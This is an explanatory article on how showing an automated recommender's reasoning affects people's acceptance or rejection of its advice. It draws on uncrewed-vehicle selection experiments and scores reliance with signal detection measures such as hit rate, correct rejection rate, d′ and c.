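# How showing an automated recommender's reasoning changes people's reliance on its advice

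## The recommender, its human supervisor and how reliance is scored

An automated recommender, or decision aid, is software that compares the options in a decision and proposes one to a person, who accepts or overrules it. People use these aids in defence, aviation, healthcare and many other fields. The aids usually improve decisions, but they make mistakes, so the person has to tell good advice from bad. Automation transparency means showing some of an aid's reasoning beside its advice so that the person can check it. Psychologists have run experiments to find out whether the extra information helps people catch mistakes or mostly makes them more willing to agree.

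Much of the direct evidence comes from one simulated task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two uncrewed ground, surface or aerial vehicles for each of a series of missions. The better vehicle depended on how soon it would arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it would burn. Each of these capabilities had a stated percentage weight, and events such as rain on a vehicle's path could raise or lower its scores. The recommender labelled its recommended vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B, and the student had 25 seconds to choose. Plan A was the wrong vehicle on a quarter of the missions. The students knew from their training that the recommender was only "reasonably reliable".

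### Misuse, disuse and trust

A supervisor can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. Lee and See describe real cases of each in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

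To measure misuse and disuse in experiments with a recommender, researchers now define them for each piece of advice. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. These definitions leave out part of the older meaning. Someone who accepts Plan A without looking at anything else has over-relied in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, even if Plan A happens to be right for that mission, but researchers would score the decision as a success.

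Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It differs from reliance, which is what the person does with the advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator who trusts an aid may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

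Researchers have often treated trust and dependence as interchangeable, a habit that Patton (2023) criticises in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found a low average correlation between the two. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about what people do with advice.

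(Alarm research uses *reliance* more narrowly. There, as Patton explains, it means agreeing with a system that signals nothing wrong, and *compliance* means agreeing with an alert. The UV recommender proposes a plan on every mission, so it has no silent state and the distinction does not arise.)

Discussions of trust often make *calibration* the goal, meaning a level of trust that matches what the automation can do. But calibrated trust in the recommender overall is not enough for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice. Suppose a person knows that the recommender is right three times in four, and so accepts its advice three times in four, but at random. That person will be right on 62.5% of missions, which is worse than the 75% available from accepting everything. The person needs to know which quarter of the advice is wrong, and cannot learn this from the recommender's overall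 accuracy.

### Why designers proposed showing the reasoning

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from earlier findings that operators sometimes doubted automated agents because they could not tell what state an agent was in or why it was behaving as it did. Displaying the agent's reasoning was meant to let operators judge when to step in. The report states that this need not raise trust, since an operator who learns from the display that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and her colleagues also expected a drawback, because a fuller display gives the operator more to read and process.

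van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe this approach as "seeing into" the automation. (The word transparency has an almost opposite use in remote-controlled robotics, where a good interface is one that the operator can forget about.) They connect it to an awkward feature of supervisory work: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively when something does go wrong. Seeing into the automation might ease that problem without giving up the benefits of automating.

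The 2014 report's Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model sorts what a display can reveal into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its projection of what will happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. Chen and colleagues did not intend every level to be necessary. They suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected outcome.

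Researchers can turn the levels into a display in many ways, so two papers that both report an effect of "high transparency" may have shown their participants quite different things. In the UV task, low transparency corresponds roughly to Level 1 and high transparency to all three levels, so comparing the two cannot show which level caused any difference. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 paper on a different decision task, "high" transparency refers to an estimate of how confident the automation is in its advice. Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence as separate information that a designer can add to a low- or high-transparency display. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, eight based their displays on the three-level model, and an earlier review that they cite found that researchers assigned different information to the same level.

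### The four outcomes

Researchers use ideas from signal detection theory to score how people respond to advice. Psychologists first applied the theory to tasks such as hearing a faint tone against noise. Correct advice corresponds to the tone, and accepting advice corresponds to reporting a tone. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
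|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is incorrect** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

Chen and colleagues list a fifth possibility, in which the operator rightly rejects bad advice but then makes another wrong choice. This cannot happen in the UV task because there are only two vehicles, so an operator who rejects the wrong one is left with the correct one.

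The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect recommendations that the person rejects. With a 75% reliable recommender, 75 missions in a block of 100 count toward the hit rate and only 25 count toward the correct rejection rate.

### Sensitivity and bias

Neither rate alone shows how well a person judges advice, because accepting everything gives a hit rate of 100% and rejecting everything gives a correct rejection rate of 100%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one number for how well the person tells correct advice from incorrect, and another for the person's general tendency to accept or reject advice.

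Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Every trial leaves the person with an impression of some strength; here, that would be how sound the advice looks. Correct advice looks sounder on average, but the impressions vary, and some bad advice looks better than some good advice. The person accepts whatever looks sounder than a certain cut-off, the *criterion*. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from correct advice and the average impression from incorrect advice, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between those averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate (1 minus the correct rejection rate), the formulas are:

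$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell correct advice from incorrect, and larger values mean better discrimination. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting advice.

A person who accepts 85% of correct advice and rejects 72% of incorrect advice has H = 0.85 and F = 0.28. The normal scores are z(0.85) ≈ 1.04 and z(0.28) ≈ −0.58, so d′ ≈ 1.04 − (−0.58) = 1.62 and c ≈ −(1.04 − 0.58)/2 = −0.23. The negative c indicates a slight tendency to accept advice.

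The percentages are real averages from the 64 students in the 2024 experiment who worked without confidence labels, on the missions where they saw the low-transparency display. Tatasciore and colleagues report a mean d′ of 1.79 for that condition, not 1.62, because they calculated d′ for each student before averaging, and z is not linear. A d′ recomputed from published average rates is likely to differ from the reported mean for the same reason.

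The formulas assume that the impressions from correct and from incorrect advice are both normally distributed with the same spread. If they aren't, d′ will shift even when only the person's bias has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this assumption can't be tested from plain yes-or-no decisions, such as accepting or rejecting advice.

A negative c can be the best setting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, so whether a person over-relies depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful and the recommender is right 75% of the time, leaning toward accepting its advice produces more correct decisions. For the person in the example, with d′ fixed at 1.62, the best c is about −0.68. The person would then accept 93% of correct advice, reject only 55% of incorrect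 advice, and be right on about 84% of missions, up from about 82%. Someone who cares only about the total score would therefore do best to accept nearly half of the recommender's errors, but that would be a terrible policy where an accepted error might sink a ship.

### What overall accuracy hides

The most natural measure of success is the share of missions on which the person chooses the right vehicle, but this share can be high even when the person catches none of the recommender's errors. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a 75% reliable recommender scores 75%. The same behaviour scores 80% in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which used an 80% reliable recommender, so a higher score in one experiment than in another may reflect only a more reliable recommender.

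The problem remains for people who do some checking. Suppose that in a block of 100 missions, one person accepts 64 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejects 18 of the 25 incorrect ones. Another accepts all 75 correct recommendations and rejects 7 incorrect ones. Both make the right decision 82 times, but the first accepts 7 incorrect recommendations and the second accepts 18, which is a large difference if the supervisor's job is to stop errors.

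Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems. Sixteen reported decision accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, which likewise mixes agreement with good advice and agreement with bad advice. Their argument for measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately is the same as the argument for reporting both a hit rate and a correct rejection rate.

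When a person accepts every recommendation, H and F are both 1, their z-scores are infinite, and d′ is undefined. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers then set d′ to 0. The 2024 UV experiment used a common correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. With 75 correct and 25 incorrect recommendations, this correction gives someone who accepts everything a d′ of about 0.42, only because the two rates have different denominators. A small positive d′ with a strongly negative c may therefore come from someone who checked nothing.

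### Comparing scores across studies

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit, as the UV experiments do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* instead counts catching an error as a hit and changing something that was true as a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats human monitoring as a search for signs of risk or faulty behaviour. Under this error-detection convention, the person in the worked example has a hit rate of 72% instead of 85%. The d′ stays at 1.62, but c changes sign to +0.23, so a reader who misses the switch will mistake a lean toward accepting advice for a lean toward suspicion.

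A harder problem is that people can accept advice without being influenced by it. The students in the 2024 experiment first practised without the recommender and chose the better vehicle on about 83% of those missions. Many of them would presumably have picked Plan A on many later missions with no advice at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when a person's own first decision already matches the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final decision. Most of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. The UV task shows the advice without first asking for an unaided decision, so its hit rate does not separate people who followed the recommender from people who reached the same answer on their own.

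This matters less when the same people see two displays on comparable missions, since their unaided skill should be much the same under both. If the hit rate rises under a fuller display, people may still be either deferring more or using the display to reach the right answer themselves. If they are only deferring more, they should also accept more of the incorrect advice, so the correct rejection rate should fall.

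## What the low- and high-transparency displays show

What a fuller display contains and how the recommender goes wrong affect how easily a person can use the display to work out the right answer instead of deferring to the recommender. The Western Australian group has run several versions of the UV task, and small differences between them affect how comparable their results are.

### A mission from start to finish

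Each mission opens on an aerial map of a rural, coastal or urban area, with a box marking the area to search. The map shows two vehicles, each with a line tracing its route to the box. A separate window contains a mission statement, which is included to make the exercise look realistic and does not affect which vehicle is better.

Each vehicle's scores for time to destination, discoverability and fuel consumption appear next to it. Lower is better on all three. Another window shows the importance weights as percentages. The researchers, not the recommender, set these weights in advance for each mission.

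Four yellow symbols stand for environmental factors such as rain, traffic or a thunderstorm. Each has a letter for the capability it affects (T, D or F), a plus or minus sign, and a number for the size of the effect. A factor counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's path. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues placed between one and three of the four on a path and the rest elsewhere on the map as distractors. An alerts window lists all four in words, so people have to look at the map to see which ones matter.

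The recommendation window shows Plan A and Plan B, with a button for each and a countdown. In the 2024 experiment, running out of time counted as a wrong answer. After each mission, participants learn whether the recommender was right and whether they were, so they can track its record.

The time limit varies between versions. Participants had 60 seconds in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) and 25 seconds in the 2024 experiment. In one of the two experiments in the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants previewed the map for six seconds, without the vehicles' scores or the advice, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. In the other, they saw everything at once and had 30 seconds.

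Participants also learn to choose a vehicle by hand before they learn about the recommender and its display. Their training begins with a presentation of 15 to 25 minutes, followed by 20 practice missions with no recommender.

### How the weights decide the answer

The better vehicle is the one that leads on capabilities with the larger total weight. For a mission weighted 45%, 45% and 10%, Gegoff and colleagues explain that a participant has to consider either the two large weights together (90%) or one large weight and the small one (55%). The size of a lead does not matter, so a vehicle that arrives one minute sooner gets the full weight for time, just as it would if it arrived an hour sooner.

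The researchers call a mission easy if one capability carries more than half the weight, as in 80%, 10% and 10%. The vehicle that leads on that capability is better, and the person can ignore the other two. They call a mission hard if no capability carries more than half the weight. In that case, the vehicle that leads on any two of the three is better, because any two weights together outweigh the third. In the 2023 study, 60% of the missions were hard.

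### An invented mission

The mission below is invented, but it follows these rules.

| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to destination | 45% | 20 | 25 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 30 | 35 |
| Fuel consumption | 10% | 50 | 40 |

A storm on vehicle 1's path adds 8 to its time. The other three factors lie off both paths and change nothing.

Vehicle 2 is the right choice because the storm raises vehicle 1's time from 20 to 28, which is worse than vehicle 2's 25. Vehicle 2 therefore leads on time and fuel, which together make up 55% of the weighting. Someone who overlooked the storm would choose vehicle 1, which seems to lead on time and discoverability, together 90% of the weighting.

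### The low-transparency display

With low transparency, the person sees a table of the three capabilities, with taller rows for those with more weight. For the invented mission, the rows for time and discoverability would be equally tall, and the row for fuel would be much shorter.

The low-transparency display is close to having no explanation at all, which matters for any comparison that uses it as the baseline. The percentages are already on screen, so the row heights add no new fact about the mission. They show only that the recommender has taken the weights into account, since all the rows are the same height in the practice missions without the recommender.

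### The high-transparency display

The high-transparency display keeps the sized rows and adds labels to the table that mark one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" on each capability. It also adds a separate panel with three bar graphs, one for each capability, with Plan A's bar always on the left. The length of each bar represents the score that the recommender calculated, which also appears inside the bar. Shorter bars are better, and a green outline surrounds the better bar of each pair.

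The graphs also show how the recommender reached each score. If it considered an environmental factor, the factor's symbol appears above the bar, with the amount the recommender added or subtracted above the symbol.

Suppose the recommender handles the invented mission correctly and proposes vehicle 2 as Plan A. For time, vehicle 2's bar reads 25 and vehicle 1's reads 28, with a storm symbol and "+8" above it. Vehicle 2 has the green outline. For discoverability, vehicle 2's bar reads 35 and vehicle 1's reads 30, and vehicle 1 has the outline. For fuel, the bars read 40 and 50, and vehicle 2 has the outline. The person still has to combine the outlines with the weights to see that Plan A leads on 55% of the weight.

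Tatasciore and colleagues treat the adjusted scores as projected outcomes, so they class this display as reaching Level 3 of the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. The projection is modest because the person learns how long the recommender expects vehicle 1 to take in the storm, but not how likely the mission is to succeed or how uncertain the figure of 28 is.

### The medium version

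In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues compared the high display with a medium one instead of the low one. The medium display had the same table, with its "better" and "poorer" labels, and the same bars with the final scores. It lacked the factor symbols, the amounts added or subtracted, and the green outlines. In the invented mission, the graph would show 28 on vehicle 1's time bar but not how that number was reached.

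Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, describe a sparser medium display, with sized rows and final scores but no labels in the table. They gave the recommended vehicle a larger button with a yellow outline instead of calling the options Plan A and Plan B. They compared the medium and high displays with a condition that offered no extra information, and also ran all three without recommendations.

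Each display adds to the one before it. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the same arrangement in every study they reviewed. The medium and high displays of 2023 differ mainly in the calculations, so comparing those two is a better test of whether showing the calculations helps than comparing low with high.

### Two ways for the recommender to go wrong

The recommender makes two kinds of error. It can miss a relevant factor, or notice the factor but miscalculate its effect. In an example from Gegoff and colleagues, the recommender adds only 10 minutes to a vehicle's time for a factor that should add 14. If a mission has several relevant factors, the recommender can miss one and miscalculate another.

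The recommender's advice is wrong only when it makes one or both of these errors. It does not misread the weights or count a factor that lies off the path. Having only two kinds of error makes it much more predictable than most real software, and participants learn in training what the two errors are.

The next table shows what a person with the high-transparency display would see in the invented mission, depending on how the recommender handles the storm. The storm's true effect is +8.

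| Recommender's handling of the storm | Above vehicle 1's time bar | Time scores (vehicle 1, vehicle 2) | "Better" on time | Weight led (vehicle 1, vehicle 2) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 8 (correct) | Storm symbol, +8 | 28, 25 | Vehicle 2 | 45%, 55% | Vehicle 2 (right) |
| Misses it | Nothing | 20, 25 | Vehicle 1 | 90%, 10% | Vehicle 1 (wrong) |
| Adds 3 | Storm symbol, +3 | 23, 25 | Vehicle 1 | 90%, 10% | Vehicle 1 (wrong) |
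| Adds 6 | Storm symbol, +6 | 26, 25 | Vehicle 2 | 45%, 55% | Vehicle 2 (right) |

The medium display of 2023 would show the same scores and labels but nothing above the bars. The low display would show two tall rows and a short one in all four cases, and only the vehicle named as Plan A would change.

The last row of the table depends on the rule that the size of a lead does not matter. If the task used a weighted average of the scores instead, the same arithmetic slip, adding 6 instead of 8, would produce wrong advice. The recommender would propose vehicle 1, with an average of 30.2 against 31.0 for vehicle 2. Adding the full 8 raises vehicle 1's average to 31.1, which makes vehicle 2 narrowly better.

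### Finding an error

The low-transparency display cannot reveal an error because it shows only how the recommender treated the weights, and the recommender's errors are always elsewhere. Someone who studied the row heights for the full 25 seconds would learn nothing about whether Plan A was right.

The high display can reveal an error, but only to someone who compares it with the map. In the missed-storm example, it would present vehicle 1 as Plan A, with a green outline and a "better" label on both of the heavily weighted capabilities. The scores, outlines, labels and advice would all agree because they follow from the same mistake. The wrong advice would even look stronger than the right advice, since vehicle 1 would appear to lead on 90% of the weight, while vehicle 2 really leads on only 55%.

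The missing symbol would not stand out either. The 2024 version has six bars and at most three relevant factors, so bars with nothing above them are normal. Only a person who has seen the storm on vehicle 1's path would know that a symbol is missing. A miscalculated storm is more visible because "+3" is displayed, but it looks wrong only when compared with the "+8" on the map or in the alerts window.

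The comparison is quick. For each symbol on a path, the person looks for the same symbol above the matching bar and checks that the two numbers agree. The invented mission needs one check, and no mission needs more than three. With the medium display, the person must first add 20 and 8 to get 28, then notice that the bar reads 23 instead.

The low display also gives people all of this information. Tatasciore and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that the map, the alerts and the recommendation window are the same under low and high transparency. A person using either display can therefore find any wrong advice by solving the mission by hand and checking whether the answer matches Plan A. People usually have time to do this. In the practice missions of the 2024 experiment, the students' correct decisions took about 14 seconds on average.

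But a person who solves the mission by hand learns only whether they disagree with the recommender, and the mistake may be their own. Suppose a student is right on 83% of missions unaided, roughly the average in that experiment, and the recommender is right on 75%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about a third of missions, and the student is right in only 62% of those disagreements. The mistakes may well not be independent, since a mission with three relevant factors gives both more chances to make a mistake. With the low display, the student can only redo the sum, whereas the high display lets them look for the step where the two answers diverged. They may find that the recommender missed the storm, or that they themselves counted a factor that lay off the path.

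The high display therefore makes checking easier but doesn't require it. It also makes it easier to agree without checking, because the green outlines and labels present reasons to choose Plan A. The screen alone is not enough to predict whether people will check the advice or simply agree with it.

### Errors that leave the advice right

When the recommender adds 6 for the storm instead of 8, it makes an error but still proposes the right vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues call such errors inconsequential. This one is too small to change the advice. An error can also be harmless because of its direction. Adding 12 would make vehicle 1 look slower than it is, but it is already the slower vehicle. Finally, an error can affect a capability that does not decide the result. If time carried 80% of the weight, swapping the "better" and "poorer" labels on fuel would not change the advice.

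Tatasciore and colleagues deliberately put harmless errors into the graphs on 10% of the missions where the advice was right. Without them, any error would mean that Plan A was wrong, and participants could reject the advice at the first discrepancy without working out whether it mattered.

The harmless errors do little to deter students from rejecting the advice without further thought whenever they spot an error. A block of 100 missions has seven or eight harmless errors and 25 harmful ones, so rejecting the advice after spotting an error is right about three times in four. A student who found every error and rejected the advice each time would be right on about 92 of the 100 missions.

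Gegoff and colleagues made harmless errors much more common in their 2025 study, nearly as frequent as harmful ones. The same shortcut would score at most about three percentage points higher there than accepting every recommendation, so participants had much more reason to work out how an error affected the answer.

Both studies by Gegoff and colleagues also asked participants directly whether the displayed information was accurate. In the 2023 study, participants answered the question and chose a vehicle with a single click. For the storm with "+6", the right response was "Info Inaccurate Plan A". No button was needed for accurate information with Plan B, because accurate information always came with correct advice. In the 2025 study, the question appeared on a separate screen after participants chose a vehicle, and they had three seconds to answer.

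Because the 2023 study used a combined response, participants scored a hit only if they accepted correct advice and also correctly judged the accuracy of the information. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked the "+6" did not score a hit, although the 2024 experiment would have counted that decision as one.

The 2023 study also defined reliability more strictly. It counted a mission as unreliable whenever the information was wrong, even if the advice was right. Its recommenders were 65% and 90% reliable by this definition, so they proposed the right vehicle in more than 65% and 90% of missions, respectively. The 75% reliable recommender in the 2024 experiment would be about 67% reliable by the same definition.

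## Effects on decision accuracy

In the 2024 experiment, students chose the right vehicle more often with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one. They improved almost entirely by accepting more of the recommender's correct advice; they rejected about the same share of its incorrect advice with either display. Two later experiments by the same group found a weaker benefit, which led the researchers to combine the results of six experiments.

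### The 2024 experiment

Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with the low display and 100 with the high display in a two-hour session. Tatasciore and colleagues varied which display came first so that practice would not favour either one. The two blocks of missions had similar mixes of weights, environmental factors and recommender errors. Before each block, the students watched a presentation about the display they would use next. They received course credit and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

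The researchers also showed 67 of the students a label beside each recommendation with the recommender's level of confidence. The other 64 saw no labels. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, so the group without them provides the simplest test of the display, and the group with them repeats that test on different people.

| Group and display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right overall |
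|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, low | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 81.8% |
| No labels, high | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 86.5% |
| Labels, low | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 | 83.3% |
| Labels, high | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 | 86.5% |

The last column follows from the two rates and the recommender's 75% reliability. The other figures are the paper's own averages. (A summary table in the paper gives the hit rates for all 131 students as 91% with the low display and 86% with the high one. Those two numbers are the wrong way round, since the statistical tests and the separate figures for each group all show more hits with the high display.)

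Among the students without labels, the high display raised the hit rate by 0.70 standard deviations, d′ by 0.39 and the tendency to accept advice by 0.63. On this measure, called Cohen's d, 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All three changes were statistically significant, as were the somewhat smaller ones in the group with labels. There was no sign of a difference in correct rejections.

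### How sensitivity rose while correct rejections stayed level

A rough check using average rates suggests that the students without labels became better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more willing to agree. Their hit rate rose from 85% to 91%, while their correct rejection rate went from 72% to 73%. If they had only become more willing to agree, the signal detection formulas imply that the same rise in hit rate would have lowered their correct rejection rate to about 61%.

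The display improved participants' judgement of the advice and also made them lean further toward accepting it. Both changes led them to accept more of the correct advice, but their effects on the rejection of incorrect advice roughly cancelled out. If participants' judgement had improved by the same amount without any change in their lean toward accepting, they would have accepted about 89% of correct advice and rejected about 77% of incorrect advice.

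The researchers scored running out of time as a wrong answer. The students decided faster with the high display, so some of the extra hits may have come from answering within the 25-second limit. The paper does not report how many missions timed out, but fewer timeouts should also have raised the correct rejection rate, which barely changed.

### The gain in overall accuracy

For the students without labels, the expected number of right decisions in a block of 100 missions is:

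$$\text{Low: } 75 \times 0.85 + 25 \times 0.72 = 63.75 + 18.00 = 81.75$$

$$\text{High: } 75 \times 0.91 + 25 \times 0.73 = 68.25 + 18.25 = 86.50$$

The gain is 4.75 correct decisions per 100 missions. Accepting more correct advice accounts for 4.5 of these, and rejecting more incorrect advice accounts for 0.25. Because the paper rounds the rates to whole percentages, the true gain could be about a percentage point higher or lower.

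The split partly reflects the recommender's reliability. Correct advice is three times as common as incorrect advice, so a one-point rise in the hit rate adds three times as much to the total as a one-point rise in the correct rejection rate. A display that raised the correct rejection rate by six points without changing the hit rate would have added only 1.5 missions per 100.

Greater willingness to accept the advice could not have produced the whole gain, since even the best possible level of willingness with the low display gives only about 84%. If only the total score matters, the greater willingness was not a mistake, because at their improved sensitivity the students could have gained a fraction of a point by accepting the advice slightly more often.

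### Compared with accepting everything

Accepting every recommendation would have given 75% accuracy. The students without labels scored about 7 points above that with the low display and 11.5 points above it with the high one.

Students could be more accurate than the recommender only by overruling it when it was wrong. Excluding timeouts, students using the low display overruled it on about 29 of every 100 missions, correctly on 18 and wrongly on 11. With the high display, they overruled it on 25, correctly on 18 and wrongly on about 7. The high display therefore reduced mistaken rejections by four or five per 100 missions and raised the share of rejections that were justified from about 62% to 73%.

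That still fell well short of the 92% or so available to a student who rejected the advice at every error in the graphs.

### Compared with working unaided

In unaided practice, the students who would later see no labels were right on 84% of missions, and the others on 82%. The recommender with the low display does not appear to have helped the no-label group, who scored 81.8% with it. With the high display, they scored 2.5 points above their practice level.

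But the practice score is a weak baseline. It comes from only 20 missions per student, and chance alone could move the group's average by about three points in either direction. The practice missions also always came first, and the students probably got better at solving missions by hand during the next 200, since they received feedback after each one. If so, the practice score understates how well they could have done unaided by the end, and comparing against it overstates the recommender's contribution. The practice missions may also have been easier or harder than the later ones, because the researchers describe matching the two main blocks but not the practice set. A fairer test would include a block of unaided missions and vary its position, as the researchers did with the two displays.

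The recommender with the low display could plausibly add nothing to accuracy. A student who is right 84% of the time is more accurate than the recommender, so when the two disagree and the student can't tell which answer is right, the student does best to keep their own, and the score stays at 84%. A less accurate recommender can help only if the student can identify the disagreements in which it is right, which the high display makes easier.

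### Two experiments with a weaker result

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether people do better when they can choose how much of the recommender's reasoning to see. But both of their experiments also included missions on which the researchers fixed the amount shown at low or high, so they provide two further tests of the same comparison.

| | 2024 experiment | First 2025 experiment | Second 2025 experiment |
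|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 131 | 73 | 88 |
| Reliability | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Missions with each fixed display | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Order of displays | Separate blocks | Mixed at random | Separate blocks |
| Preview of the map | None | 6 seconds | None |
| Hit rate with high display | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
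| Sensitivity | Higher | No reliable change | No reliable change overall |
| Lean toward accepting | Stronger | Stronger | No reliable change |

In the first of these experiments, the high display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% (d = 0.43). The correct rejection rate was lowest with the high display and highest with the low one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and the response criterion, c, moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Unlike the 2024 results, these are close to what one would expect if the students had mainly become more willing to agree.

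When a recommender is right 80% of the time, a four-point rise in the hit rate raises overall accuracy by 3.2 points, and any fall in the correct rejection rate lowers it by a fifth as much as that fall. Students could therefore have made slightly more correct decisions overall, even if they accepted more of the recommender's wrong advice.

The second experiment gave a more favourable result. Hits rose again with the high display (d = 0.46), and this time correct rejections showed no sign of falling. The test for sensitivity compared the low display, the high display and the block in which students could choose. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the researchers did not compare the low and high displays directly across all the students.

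In their first block, students using the high display were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect than those using the low display. In their third and last block, students using the high display were better (d = 0.60). Each student used only one display in the last block, so this comparison was between different people.

### Why the benefit may have shrunk

Tatasciore and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of benefit in the first 2025 experiment: the preview, the mixing of displays, and too little practice.

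During the preview, a student could work out which factors lay on a vehicle's path. The high display's graphs may therefore have added less, since they also show which factors the recommender took into account. The researchers write only that the preview may have "somehow" weakened the benefit.

Because the displays were mixed at random, a student might have calculations to check on one mission and none on the next. The researchers suggest that this disrupted students' strategies and kept them from finding quick ways to use the graphs. Switching attention between the two layouts may also have been a strain. The researchers cite unpublished data in which the fuller display helped people more if they were good at focusing on relevant information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), from the same research programme, reports a similar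 finding.

For the second experiment, the researchers removed the preview, the label giving each mission's stakes, and the question about each mission's difficulty. They also put the displays in separate blocks. The result was closer to the 2024 result, but because they made all these changes at once, it is impossible to tell which ones mattered. The difference between the two experiments could also be partly due to chance.

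The evidence for the practice explanation comes mostly from the last block of the second experiment, and it is weaker than it appears. The comparison involved about 29 people per display, so the estimate of 0.60 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.1 to 1.1. The researchers also did not directly test whether the advantage of the high display grew between the first block and the last. They found a significant interaction between display and order, but they attribute it to students improving with practice whichever display they used. That improvement alone can produce such an interaction, because each order puts a different display in the later position.

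If practice matters, it may be practice with the task rather than with the high display. The students who used the high display in the last block had already completed one block with the low display and one in which they could choose the display, so some of them may hardly have seen the high display before. But they would have had 100 missions in which to learn how weights and environmental factors combine. Someone who already knows how to solve a mission can use the graphs to check their own working, while a beginner may have to learn the task and the graphs at the same time.

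The 2025 experiments also had less chance of detecting a change in sensitivity. With 50 missions per display and an 80% reliable recommender, each student saw only 10 incorrect recommendations per display, compared with 25 in 2024. Catching one more error therefore raised a student's correct rejection rate by 10 percentage points instead of 4. The researchers had calculated that 73 students would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, a figure they took from their earlier work. But noisier individual scores make the same underlying improvement look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

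The students' expectations of the recommender also differed. The 2025 training called it "a highly reliable system", a stronger endorsement than students received in 2024. Someone who expects few errors has less reason to read the graphs closely. This may explain the weaker result, but it is a guess, because the researchers do not suggest it and neither experiment varied reliability.

### Six experiments together

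Faced with results that did not match their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined all of their UV experiments that had compared fixed low and high displays. There were six, including the two new ones. The other four appear to be the 2024 experiment and three with the same comparison but a different second question:

- Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide.
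- *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), by the same two authors, tested feedback that told participants to check more carefully when their trust was inappropriate.
- An experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) added a second task that participants had to do without automation.

For each experiment, the researchers took the difference between the high and low displays on each outcome. They then averaged these differences using a random-effects model, giving more weight to experiments with more precise estimates. This model allows the true effect to vary between experiments. When results differ as much as these do, it usually gives a wider margin of error than a model that assumes a single true effect.

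On average, the high display produced more hits and higher sensitivity, did not reliably change the correct rejection rate, and made people lean further toward accepting advice. This combined result has the same pattern as the 2024 experiment. All four earlier studies found higher sensitivity with the high display. The second 2025 experiment also did, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference between low and high that excluded zero. The p-value of 0.07 for the same experiment does not contradict this, because it comes from a test for any difference among three conditions, including the one in which students chose their display, while the interval compares only low with high.

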